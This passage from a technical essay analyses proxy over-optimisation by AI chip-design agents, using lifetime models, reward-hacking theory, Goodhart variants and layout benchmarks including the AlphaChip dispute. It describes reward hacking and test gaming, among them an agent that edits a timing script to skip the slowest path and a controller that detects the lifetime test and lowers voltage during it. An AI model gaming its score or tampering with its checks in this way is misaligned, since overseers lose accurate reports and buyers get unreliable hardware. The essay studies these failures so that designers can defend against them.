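Engineers often give up some of a chip's lifetime to gain speed, and they are often right to do so. The trade-off becomes a failure when the agent raises throughput so far that the owner gets less from the chip than a slower version would have provided. To find that point, designers have to define what they want separately from the score and track both during the search.

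### An exact definition

Let $M(d)$ be the score of a design $d$, and let $G(d)$ be its value to the designers if they knew exactly how it would behave in service. The agent moves through a series of designs $d_0, d_1, d_2$ and so on. Proxy over-optimisation happens when a step raises the score and lowers the value:

$$M(d_{t+1}) > M(d_t) \quad\text{and}\quad G(d_{t+1}) < G(d_t).$$

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same pair of inequalities to detect over-optimisation in language-model systems. Nobody can observe $G$ directly, so the paper uses an independent assessment of the task instead. For a chip, that could be accelerated tests on samples or a lifetime model that the agent does not optimise against.

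One bad step can be a fluke, so it helps to look for a lasting turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the strength of optimisation beyond which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. (In machine learning, reward hacking usually means getting high scores with poor results.) An imperfect proxy need not have such a threshold, and the paper also describes cases in which the true reward improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. A chip's value would improve throughout if even the agent's fastest option reduced lifetime and reliability only slightly. It would fall from the start if human engineers had already used up the safe margin.

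A score can also rise without the system getting better or worse. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because it used vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system identified defects no more precisely than before, but nothing got worse, so the definition does not cover this case.

### Trades, errors, bugs and tampering

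A deliberate trade of lifetime for speed can produce the same chip as over-optimisation, so nobody can tell the two apart by inspecting the chip. The difference is in what the designers knew and accepted. If they see the lifetime estimate next to the speed and still choose the faster chip, that chip had the higher $G$ all along. Microsoft's proposal to overclock servers only while they have wear to spare is a deliberate trade of this kind.

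Ordinary modelling errors are often harmless. If a simulator overstates every design's throughput by the same amount, the agent still picks the same design because, as Wahi points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Errors do damage when they differ between designs and the search can find the overrated ones. Wahi counts both wrongly assessed and omitted requirements as proxy error. A throughput score that ignores wear is an error of omission, even if the throughput figure itself is accurate.

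A bug is a departure from the specification. The processor core that slowed down in long runs had a bug, and the ten-iteration test that missed it was a poor proxy. The two problems can occur together, but they need different repairs. An over-optimised chip may meet its full specification. In that case there is no faulty circuit to correct, so the engineers have to change the score or the limits on the search.

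Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a game-playing agent that alters the sensor that counts its points. A design agent would be tampering if it edited a timing script so that the tool skipped the slowest signal path. The reported speed would then be false, whereas a chip that wears out early does run at its reported speed until it fails. Ignored wear would instead fall under the paper's category of "negative side effects", which it illustrates with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way because the vase does not affect the reward.

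*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise it. Engineers still have reason to distinguish tampering from proxy over-optimisation, because locking the agent out of the measuring scripts prevents tampering but does nothing to reduce wear.

### Deriving the turning point

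Suppose a chip runs at $f$ times its normal speed and lasts $L(f)$ years. The owner plans to retire it after a service life of $S$ years even if it still works. The work it delivers, counted in years of work at normal speed, is

$$W = f \times \min(L(f),\, S).$$

The minimum appears because the chip stops working when it fails or when the owner retires it, whichever comes first. Let $S$ be 5 years, which *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) treats as typical for data-centre server components. Let $L$ be $10/f^2$ years, the form that Black's equation for electromigration gives when $n = 2$ and the clock speeds up at constant voltage and temperature.

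At low speeds the chip outlasts its service life, so $W = 5f$ and work increases with speed. At high speeds the chip fails first, so $W = f \times 10/f^2 = 10/f$ and running faster reduces total work. The two regions meet where $L = S$, so $10/f^2 = 5$ and $f = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

| Speed $f$ (the score) | Lifetime $L$ | Work $W$, all chips failing at $L$ | Expected work, lifetimes varying around $L$ | Share failed within 5 years, lifetimes varying |
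|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 5.0 | 4.9 | 13% |
| 1.41 | 5 years | 7.1 | 5.7 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 5.0 | 4.9 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.1 years | 3.3 | 3.3 | Over 99% |

At $f = 2$, the chip does the same total work over its lifetime as at normal speed, but finishes it sooner. At $f = 3$, the throughput score triples, but the chip does a third less work over its lifetime than at normal speed.

The existence of a turning point depends on how steeply lifetime falls. If $L = L_0 f^{-k}$, where $L_0$ is the lifetime at normal speed, then beyond the point where $L = S$ the work is $L_0 f^{1-k}$. This falls only if $k$ is greater than 1, in which case the peak is at

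$$f^* = \left(\frac{L_0}{S}\right)^{1/k}.$$

Memory cells that can be written only a fixed number of times have $k = 1$. They deliver the same total number of inferences at any speed, but running them faster makes the chip fail sooner.

A different definition moves the boundary. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a definition by Laidlaw and co-workers, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than a reference policy. Take the chip at normal speed as the reference, and suppose the agent's fastest option is $f = 1.8$. That chip delivers 5.6 against the reference's 5.0, so the proxy is not hackable. By the step-by-step definition, the agent over-optimised as soon as it went past 1.41, where the chip would have delivered 7.1. A company could use Laidlaw's test to judge whether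 it should have used the agent at all, and the step-by-step test to decide when to stop it.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula for $W$ assumes that all chips of one design fail at the same age. The last two columns of the table instead use a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve) with a mean of $L$ and a spread parameter of 0.5, the value that Ramachandran and colleagues use for individual processor structures. The peak stays at 1.41 but becomes lower and flatter, and 60% of the chips at the peak fail before the end of their service life. A buyer who could accept only 5% would have to run the chips at about 0.88 of normal speed and give up 23% of the greatest expected work. That can be sensible when one failure halts a job running on thousands of chips. $W$ is therefore also a proxy that an agent could over-optimise.

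Constant temperature is the most generous assumption. Microsoft projected that a 23% faster clock would cut the lifetime of air-cooled servers from five years to less than one, which corresponds to a $k$ of at least 7.8. With $k = 8$ and the other numbers unchanged, the turning point drops from 1.41 to 1.09, so the safe gain in speed shrinks from 41% to 9%.

The formula also leaves out replacements. Let a year of work at normal speed be worth $v$, and let a new chip cost $p$, including labour and lost time. An owner who replaces every failed chip earns $vf - p/\min(L, S)$ a year. Beyond $f = 1.41$ this equals $vf - pf^2/10$, which is highest at $f = 5v/p$. If a replacement costs as much as 2.5 years of normal work is worth, the best speed is 2. If it costs more than about 3.5 years of normal work, the best speed is 1.41 again. If replacements were free and instant, throughput would be the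 right score. The calculation may also include carbon emissions. *Aging-Aware Online Distributed Scheduling for Lifecycle Carbon Reduction in Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2026) assigns each period of use a share of the carbon emitted in making the server, in proportion to the lifetime that the period consumes.

### Why a requirement works better than a reward for long life

In the simple model, extra lifetime has no value once the chip outlasts its service life. A score that keeps rewarding it steers the agent towards a worse design. If the agent maximised $f \times L$ with no limit at $S$, the score would be $10/f$, and the slowest chip would score highest. At half speed the chip would last 40 years and score 20, but it would deliver only 2.5 years' worth of work before the owner retired it. If the agent instead maximised speed subject to the requirement $L \ge S$, it would choose $f =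 1.41$, which is also where $W$ is highest.

Several published measures count the work hardware does over its whole life. *Design and Evaluation of Hybrid Fault Detection Systems* introduced one called Mean Work To Failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, divide a processor's cost by the computing it can deliver before it fails, which they estimate as MTTF multiplied by the number of transistors in active cores. They apply this measure to packages built from several small dies and find that the cheapest arrangement to manufacture can be a poor choice over its whole life. A variant of their model accounts for the reduced output of a chip that gradually loses cores. Their measure usefully includes lifetime, but it has no cut-off at retirement. It therefore suits comparing similar designs better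 than an open-ended search, in which an agent could collect credit for decades of service that nobody will use.

### Hard cases

A racing engine that lasts one weekend is good if the team planned for one weekend. It only has to run for a few hours, so the team wants power that would ruin a road car's engine. The racing engine would be over-optimised if a design agent kept raising its power until it usually failed two laps from the finish.

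A chip that its owner replaces every two years works the same way. With $S = 2$, the turning point moves to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A chip at twice normal speed then delivers 4.0, compared with 2.0 at normal speed, whereas the five-year owner gained nothing from the extra speed. Whether a chip is over-optimised can therefore depend on how long the buyer plans to keep it.

However, somebody chooses the two-year replacement cycle. *An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency* (2025) optimises the replacement date, and finds that plans with cycles of varying length that account for future servers balance performance, cost and environmental impact better. If a company replaces its chips every two years because they break by then, the cycle is a result of the design and can't be the standard for judging it. Designers have to fix $S$ before the search begins, or they can excuse any early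 failure by calling its date the planned retirement date.

Early failure alone is weak evidence of proxy over-optimisation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an analysis of the 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and some failed much earlier than expected. That is a serious shortfall in a machine that ran for nearly seven years, but it does not show that anyone had pushed a throughput score too far. Under the definition, the same change must raise the score and lower the value.

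Whether a trade-off counts as proxy over-optimisation also depends on whose wants define $G$. A manufacturer that earns money from replacements may be content with a chip that fails just after its warranty ends. An agent that designs such a chip leaves the buyer worse off but serves the manufacturer, which set its score. This is a conflict of interest between manufacturer and buyer, and a better proxy for the manufacturer's wishes would make it worse.

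### When a proxy is hackable

All of this concerns what an agent did. Skalse and colleagues ask a question that engineers can answer beforehand: could any improvement in the proxy make things worse? They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

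where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under $R_1$ and $R_2$. In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Let each policy always produce one design, and let $J_1$ be throughput and $J_2$ be $W$. Moving from $f = 1.41$ to $f = 3$ raises throughput but cuts the work from 7.1 to 3.3, so throughput is a hackable proxy for work. If the agent can only choose speeds up to 1.41, throughput and work always rise together and the pair is unhackable. The pair is also unhackable if the agent can only choose speeds 1 and 2, because the work is the same at both, and hackability requires work to fall as throughput rises. Whether throughput is a safe score therefore depends on which designs the agent can reach.

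Skalse and colleagues prove that safety of this kind is rare when the agent can choose any mixture of behaviours. Suppose designs A, B and C have throughputs of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and deliver 5.0, 5.5 and 7.0 units of work. Both measures rank the designs in the same order. A policy that produces A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time has an average throughput of 1.18 and average work of 5.9. Switching from this mixture to B raises throughput but lowers work, so allowing mixtures makes the pair hackable. Over the set of all policies, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank every policy identically and those in which one reward is constant.

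The result is much more favourable for finite sets of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist. A factory produces one finished design, not a random mixture, so the finite case fits the final choice among candidates fairly well. The result also gives formal support to the old engineering habit of restricting what the optimiser may change.

In an example with a cleaning robot, the same work suggests as a rule of thumb that a reward can safely leave things out if, in total, they matter less than any single item it includes. By this rule, chip engineers can ignore wear if the largest difference in wear between candidates is worth less than the smallest difference in throughput that the score can register. This condition holds for candidates that differ only in the order of their calculations, but it fails badly when the score registers a 1% gain in speed and the candidates' lifetimes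 differ by a factor of ten.

If a proxy is hackable, raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward, but Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent may never come across a pair of policies for which this happens.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The hardware examples below are illustrations.

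In the **regressional** form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose an agent ranks a thousand layouts with a noisy estimate of their speed. If the errors vary as much as the true speeds do, and both follow bell curves, half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. The winner is still likely to be a good layout, so this form usually causes disappointment rather than harm. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that while normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect, if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the goal gets worse as the score rises among the top candidates. A speed estimator that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong is therefore more dangerous than one that is always slightly off.

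In an **extremal** failure, optimisation pushes the design out of the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the function $W$, for example, faster chips deliver more work up to $f = 1.41$, and a team that had only ever built chips in that range would have good data showing that throughput is a sound measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from an insufficient model, such as a lifetime formula fitted to chips at 0.8 to 0.9 volts that misses how sharply the oxide breaks down at 1.1 volts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes suddenly as optimisation gets stronger.

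In the causal form of over-optimisation, the proxy and the goal are correlated because of a third factor, and the agent raises the proxy without changing that factor. For example, wires manufactured thick and free of voids have low resistance, which makes a chip fast, and they also resist electromigration well. Among chips of the same design, the faster ones might well last longer. An agent that gains speed by raising the voltage does not improve the wires, so the link between speed and long life no longer holds.

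In **adversarial** over-optimisation, another party with its own aims exploits the measure. A supplier whose pay depends on the lifetime test could add a power controller that detects the test, lowers the voltage while the test runs, and raises it again for customers. A capable design agent could find the same trick. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models it studied too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that its findings might not hold for models that could.

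An agent overdriving a chip for throughput is mainly an example of the extremal form of proxy over-optimisation. Searching beyond the designs that led people to trust the score is enough to cause it, even without noise or deception.

### The argument, premise by premise

A design agent will choose a chip that wears out early if four premises hold: the score omits wear, some of the available moves increase speed by adding physical stress, the optimiser is strong enough to find those moves, and no later check rejects the result. The stress must also be large enough to push the chip's lifetime below its service life. In the simple model, raising $f$ from 1 to 1.41 halves the lifetime without taking it below the service life. The evidence for the premises comes from separate studies, and none of them shows all four holding for a single chip.

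Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this reasoning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, everything people value draws on shared limited resources, and the agent's reward covers only some of it. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. They add that this "may not even be suboptimal". A loss is certain only under further conditions, including that the lowest possible level is low enough. For a chip, the outcome therefore depends partly on how short its lifetime can get.

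Many agents that pursue speed are trained without an explicit measure of wear, but agents that design a chip's power grid are not. *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (2026) gives the reward weights of one reinforcement-learning set-up for chip optimisation: 10 for total slack (a measure of how much time signals have to spare), 3 for worst slack, 3 for power, 3 for area, and a bonus of 10 for fixing a violation. None of these measures wear. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimization of Workload-Aware Power Delivery Networks* (2026), by contrast, an agent sets the widths of a chip's power wires to save routing area, within explicit limits on voltage drop and electromigration, a form of wear. A reward can also account for wear indirectly. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) learns a reward from experts' layouts because an expert-level reward is hard to write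 by hand. If those experts kept hot blocks apart, the learned reward may favour doing the same.

The physics of wear leaves little doubt that some design choices increase speed by putting more stress on the chip. *TRINITY* (2018), a controller for processors with memory stacked on top, improved performance over a fixed 0.5 GHz clock but lowered reliability by 24%, according to models of electromigration and oxide breakdown. Other routes to higher throughput, such as parallel units, can be gentler. In simulation, *Managing Performance-Reliability Tradeoffs in Multicore Processors* (Song, Mukhopadhyay and Yalamanchili, 2015) found that evening out wear across a chip's cores extended its life by up to 15% with minimal impact on performance. An agent may not control voltage or clock speed, but even one that only places blocks affects wear, because it decides where current and heat concentrate.

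If one candidate in a thousand is overstressed and faster than all the others, an agent that draws a thousand independent candidates and keeps the fastest will choose an overstressed design 63% of the time. With ten thousand candidates, it almost always will. However, Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning commonly settles on policies that are far from the best available, and a weak optimiser may stop before the turning point. How much this helps depends on how steeply wear rises with speed. A 14% gain in speed is safe in the simple model with $k = 2$, but if it came from voltage and clock speed with $k = 8$, it would already be past the turning point. This protection also weakens as optimisers improve.

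**No later check rejects the result.** Of the premises, this one is the least likely to hold in ordinary commercial chip design. *Academia x Industry* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent explores designs with quick checks, then validates them with slow sign-off tools. Commercial sign-off normally includes limits on the current in each wire. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, such limits raise the floor for lifetime, and if that floor is at or above the service life, reducing lifetime to the floor does not harm the owner.

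The first and last premises also tend not to be true at the same time. A company may leave wear out of the score because it trusts sign-off to catch wear problems, so evidence that scores omit wear is not evidence that finished chips will have those problems. The last premise is more plausible where checks are limited, as with experimental memories, research prototypes, and machines whose owners let software raise the clock after delivery. It can also be true of commercial chips if the checks are based on cooler or lighter use than the chip will get, as with the imagined accelerator whose wires failed in the fourth year.

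## Evidence from chip layout that proxies mislead

Researchers can check a layout agent's score fairly directly by taking the layout through the remaining design steps and comparing the early estimate with the final speed, power and area. Several groups have done this on dozens of circuits. Their results are the best evidence from chip design that a proxy can mislead an optimiser, although none of the groups measured lifetime.

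### Macro placement and its quick estimates

A chip combines large ready-made blocks called macros, most of which are memories, with small logic gates called standard cells. The Ariane processor core, a common test case, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. Macro placement comes first. Other software then places the cells around the macros, builds the network that distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. A badly placed macro can force wires into detours that later steps cannot undo.

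The later steps are slow. In *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026), carrying one layout through to its final wiring took 3.7 hours on average. At that rate, scoring 1,000 layouts one after another would take 154 days. So most placement agents, including the one in *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021), learn from estimates that take seconds to compute.

The most common estimate is half-perimeter wirelength. For each net (a group of pins that one wire must connect), the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height:

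$$\text{HPWL} = \sum_{e} (w_e + h_e),$$

where $e$ runs over the nets, and $w_e$ and $h_e$ are the width and height of the rectangle around net $e$. Three pins at (10, 20), (60, 50) and (30, 90) micrometres span a rectangle 50 wide and 70 high, so the net counts as 120 micrometres. The real wire may be longer, because it has to go around macros and other wires.

Two further estimates are meant to capture crowding. Density measures how full each part of the chip is, and congestion compares the wires likely to cross an area with the room available for them. Improving one estimate can worsen another. When *MaskPlace* (2022) tightened the congestion limit on a test circuit, wirelength rose, and below a certain limit the agent could hardly find a layout that met it.

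### The reward that trained AlphaChip

Google researchers published a reinforcement-learning system for macro placement in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an outside evaluation that they expanded in late 2025, describe how it works. The agent puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A separate routine then positions clusters of standard cells, and the program calculates the reward:

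$$R = -(W + \gamma D + \lambda C).$$

$W$ is the estimated wirelength, scaled to a small number, $D$ is the density and $C$ is the congestion. The weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how much density and congestion count. The sum in brackets is the proxy cost, and lower is better. Cheng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, lowering the density weight from its default of 1.0 on the advice of Google engineers.

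Google's reference result for Ariane has a wirelength of 0.098, a density of 0.511 and a congestion of 0.868, which gives a proxy cost of 0.787. Congestion makes up 55% of this and wirelength about 12%, so cutting congestion by a tenth would lower the proxy cost by 5.5%, while the same cut in wirelength would lower it by 1.2%.

None of the three terms contains voltage, temperature, current or switching activity. Two wires of equal length add the same penalty, even if one switches on every clock cycle and the other hardly ever does. A rarely used memory adds as much to the density term as a busy one of the same size, although the busy one produces more heat. Electromigration mainly threatens power wires, and AlphaChip assumes that the power grid takes up a fixed 18% of the routing tracks. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* lists power delivery and electrical characteristics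 among the factors that determine placement quality. Some other placers include temperature in the reward.

AlphaChip's reward therefore omits wear, though it gives some protection against it by accident. It favors short wires, which have less capacitance and so need less current to switch, and its density penalty discourages the agent from packing everything into one corner.

The reward also omits timing, which engineers check before manufacture. They measure it as slack, the time left over when a signal arrives before its deadline. Negative slack means the signal is late. If signals on three paths arrive 8, 5 and 2 picoseconds late, the worst negative slack is −8 picoseconds and the total negative slack is −15 picoseconds. The worst figure limits how fast the clock can run, and the total indicates how much repair the layout needs.

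The two kinds of measure already disagreed on one block in the results that Google released before the *Nature* paper. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the agent with human designers and with RePlAce, an academic placement program. On the second block, the agent's layout had the shortest wires, the smallest area and the lowest power. Its worst timing violation, 59 picoseconds, was also the smallest of the three, but its violations added up to 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the human layout and 6.6 for RePlAce. This total is an exception in generally good results, since the preprint counts the agent's layouts as viable and the agent had the smallest total on the first and fourth blocks.

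### ChiPBench

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang et al., 2024) introduces ChiPBench, a test suite for measuring how well such layouts perform. It contains 20 circuits, including general-purpose, graphics and neural-network processors. Many older test sets supplied only the data for placement, so researchers could not take the layouts through the later design stages. ChiPBench starts from the Verilog source code and includes the files that the tools for those stages need.

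Wang and colleagues ran six AI placement algorithms on the circuits. They passed each macro layout to OpenROAD, an open-source set of chip-design tools, which completed the remaining steps. They compared the results with those from OpenROAD's default placement. A value of 1 means the result equals the default, and lower values are better for both wirelength and total negative slack.

ChiPFormer, an offline reinforcement-learning method (it learns from a fixed collection of earlier layouts), cut macro wirelength by about a third, to 0.681 of the default. But its total negative slack, a measure of timing violations, was about a third larger, at 1.355 times the default. MaskPlace, which also uses reinforcement learning, had the worst macro wirelength of the six, at 1.681 times the default, but its total negative slack was slightly better than the default, at 0.978. Choosing between these two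 methods by macro wirelength would therefore have favored the one with worse timing.

AutoDMP shows the same gap without using reinforcement learning. It uses Bayesian optimisation to tune the settings of DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program. Since these different optimisers fail in the same way, the most likely cause is the proxy they share.

Wang and colleagues examined one circuit, ariane133, more closely. After the first placement, the tools look for signals that will arrive late and repair them, partly by inserting buffers, small amplifiers that divide a long wire into shorter pieces. The delay of a plain wire grows roughly with the square of its length, so each half of a divided wire has about a quarter of the original delay, and the two together have about half, plus the buffer's own delay. The paper attributes the gap between the early estimate and the final timing to the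 tools inserting fewer buffers during this repair, which a wirelength estimate made beforehand cannot take into account.

A later version of the benchmark produced even less favourable results. Wang and colleagues (2025) call the final results of AI placement unsatisfactory and blame the neglect of layout regularity and the flow of data through the circuit. Chen and Han report that in this comparison all six methods did worse overall than Hier-RTLMP, OpenROAD's built-in macro placer, which uses information about dataflow. The correlation between macro wirelength and worst negative slack was −0.08, so wirelength accounted for less than 1% of the variation in timing.

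ChiPFormer's results show that wirelength is a hackable proxy for timing, as Skalse and colleagues define the term, because moving from the default to ChiPFormer improves wirelength and worsens timing. ChiPBench compares the finished layouts of different programs, so it doesn't demonstrate proxy over-optimisation. To demonstrate that, the researchers would have to follow a single search and find the step at which a better score began to produce worse layouts.

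Whether a chip with poor slack wears out sooner depends on how the team deals with the late signals. Slowing the clock makes the chip run cooler and last longer, while raising the voltage makes it wear faster. ChiPBench measures timing, power and area, so it provides evidence that optimizing a layout proxy can lead to a disappointing design, but not evidence about the chip's lifetime.

### How early the estimate can be trusted

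Chen and Han looked for the step at which the figures become useful. They took ten ChiPBench circuits, made 20 layouts of each by varying OpenROAD's placer settings, and ran all 200 through final routing. At each earlier step, they compared the ranking of the layouts with the final ranking by worst negative slack. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

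| Figure used for ranking | Average correlation, ten circuits | Correlation, ariane133 | Time per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 hours |
| Timing before the clock network exists | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.20 hours |

Global routing plans roughly which way each wire will go, without fixing its exact track. Waiting until it is done takes 12 minutes per layout, and ranking the layouts at that point recovers most of the final ranking. Evaluating 1,000 layouts then takes about eight days instead of 154. Timing measured just before the clock network is added is hardly a better proxy than wirelength, even though it is in the right units. Measuring the right quantity helps little if the design does not yet contain what determines it, and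 this also applies to early estimates of wear.

The study shows that wirelength cannot rank reasonable layouts, which is necessary near the end of an optimiser's search. Wirelength may still separate terrible layouts from reasonable ones, but the study didn't test this because all 200 layouts came from a competent placer.

Changing the objective improved the results. Chen and Han trained a neural network to predict timing after global routing and added its prediction to the objective that DREAMPlace minimises. They then used it to make small corrections to the finished placement. On five circuits not used in training, worst negative slack improved by an average of 22% over OpenROAD's hierarchical placer, and total negative slack by 51%. Learned predictors also make errors that an optimiser can exploit, but here the gains remained after the full design flow.

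Half-perimeter wirelength can be a poor guide even to the length of the final wires. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) compared DREAMPlace, which minimises a wirelength estimate directly, with a language-model placer that never optimises wirelength. On the five designs that DREAMPlace completed, its final wires were 37% to 97% longer than the language-model placer's. On one processor block, they totalled 3.81 metres, compared with 2.29. According to the paper, the positions with the best estimates forced the router to take detours. The language-model placer's advantage was smaller on designs where macros filled less than a third of the core area, because later tools had more freedom to make up for a mediocre placement.

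There are still good reasons to compare placement algorithms by wirelength. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a model that interprets images to guide placement, argues that wirelength directly affects the physical causes of delay and power. Final timing is a noisy way to compare placers because it also reflects the choices of every later tool, and many academic test circuits lack the manufacturing data needed to calculate it. But a company deciding which layout to manufacture has that data and needs the final timing anyway. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a test suite for black-box optimisers, reports both kinds of measure for this reason.

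### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers have argued about AlphaChip since 2022, mostly over whether it beats older methods and whether outsiders can reproduce the results. This section concerns another part of the dispute, whether AlphaChip's proxy cost predicts the quality of the final layout.

Cheng and colleagues tested AlphaChip on three designs in three manufacturing technologies, making nine cases. They compared it with several rivals, including simulated annealing, an old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting the ones that make the score worse. Commercial tools then finished every layout. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre technology were the most striking of the nine:

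| Placer | Proxy cost | Final wire length | Worst violation | Total violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 230 ps | 3,013 ns | 4.51 W |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 230 ps | 1,487 ns | 4.57 W |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 144 ps | 356 ns | 4.43 W |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 205 ps | 1,203 ns | 4.82 W |
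| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 191 ps | 868 ns | 4.49 W |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 97 ps | 322 ns | 4.47 W |

The layout with the best proxy cost had the most timing violations, and the one with the worst had the fewest. Adding each layout's worst violation to the target clock period of 1,300 picoseconds gives 1,530 for the annealed layout and 1,397 for the human one, so the human layout could run nearly 10% faster despite a proxy cost 44% higher. Their total power differs by only about 1%, which gives no reason to expect a large difference in average heating. Wear would depend on how the current and heat are distributed, which the study did not measure.

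The other cases are less extreme but show a similar pattern. In six of nine comparisons between simulated annealing and Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, the layout with the lower proxy cost had the larger total of timing violations.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), three of AlphaChip's creators, had objected to an earlier version of this assessment. They said the evaluators had not pre-trained the agent, had given it a twentieth of the data-collecting processes and half the graphics processors, had stopped training too early, and had used outdated manufacturing technologies. For the expanded study, Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained model, added 7-nanometre test cases, trained for longer, and increased the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, half of Google's number.

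Most of these objections concern how well the agent optimises the proxy. More training should lower the proxy cost, but it doesn't change how well a given proxy cost predicts timing. The objection about old technologies concerns the proxy itself. Wires become congested at lower densities in modern processes, so the weights in the reward may need adjusting for older ones, and without that adjustment the proxy could look worse than it is.

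Goldie and colleagues also defended the proxy itself. They pointed out that the original study had found weak but positive correlations between the overall proxy cost and every final measure except area, which AlphaChip treats as a fixed limit. They added that machine learning often succeeds with weak proxies, such as next-word prediction in language models. The comparison is limited because random errors average out over the enormous number of words used to train a language model, while a particular layout gets nearly the same proxy cost every time. If that cost is too low, recalculating it won't correct the error.

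Goldie and colleagues criticised the original correlation study for using only one 45-nanometre circuit and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. A narrow range does weaken a correlation, but an optimiser chooses among low-cost layouts at the end of its search, so a proxy that fails in that range will fail when the final choice is made. Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in a 7-nanometre academic technology, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. The rank correlation was 0.40 for final wirelength and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 for worst negative slack and 0.09 for total negative slack. Ignoring ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs, but better total negative slack in only about 55%.

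Another part of the same assessment supports the proxy. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on this circuit and took the best layout from each run. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost also had the better total slack. The same was true of 29 of the 45 pairs from ten runs of simulated annealing. The samples are small, but they suggest that comparing the best results of repeated runs by proxy cost may work better on some circuits than the study of 30 layouts implies.

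Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, accused the AlphaChip team of questionable research practices in a separate critique, published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He drew on the first assessment by Cheng and colleagues and on an unpublished study from inside Google. Goldie and colleagues deny the accusation and note that *Nature* investigated and upheld the paper. They also say the critique contains no original data. If so, it adds no independent test of the proxy.

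Their best evidence that the proxy is good enough comes from Google's chips. In a blind study in May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks of Google's AI accelerator, the TPU, by final quality without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the blocks are confidential. Cheng and colleagues also wrote in late 2025 that the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully available.

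These results are compatible with the weak correlations. The weights may suit Google's blocks better than the public test circuits, and a company can generate several layouts and keep the one with the best final figures. Goldie and colleagues write that it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics, because the team had to deliver efficient, reliable chips. Their reply gives no failure rates for the chips that followed.

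## How optimisers exploit errors in simulators and predictors

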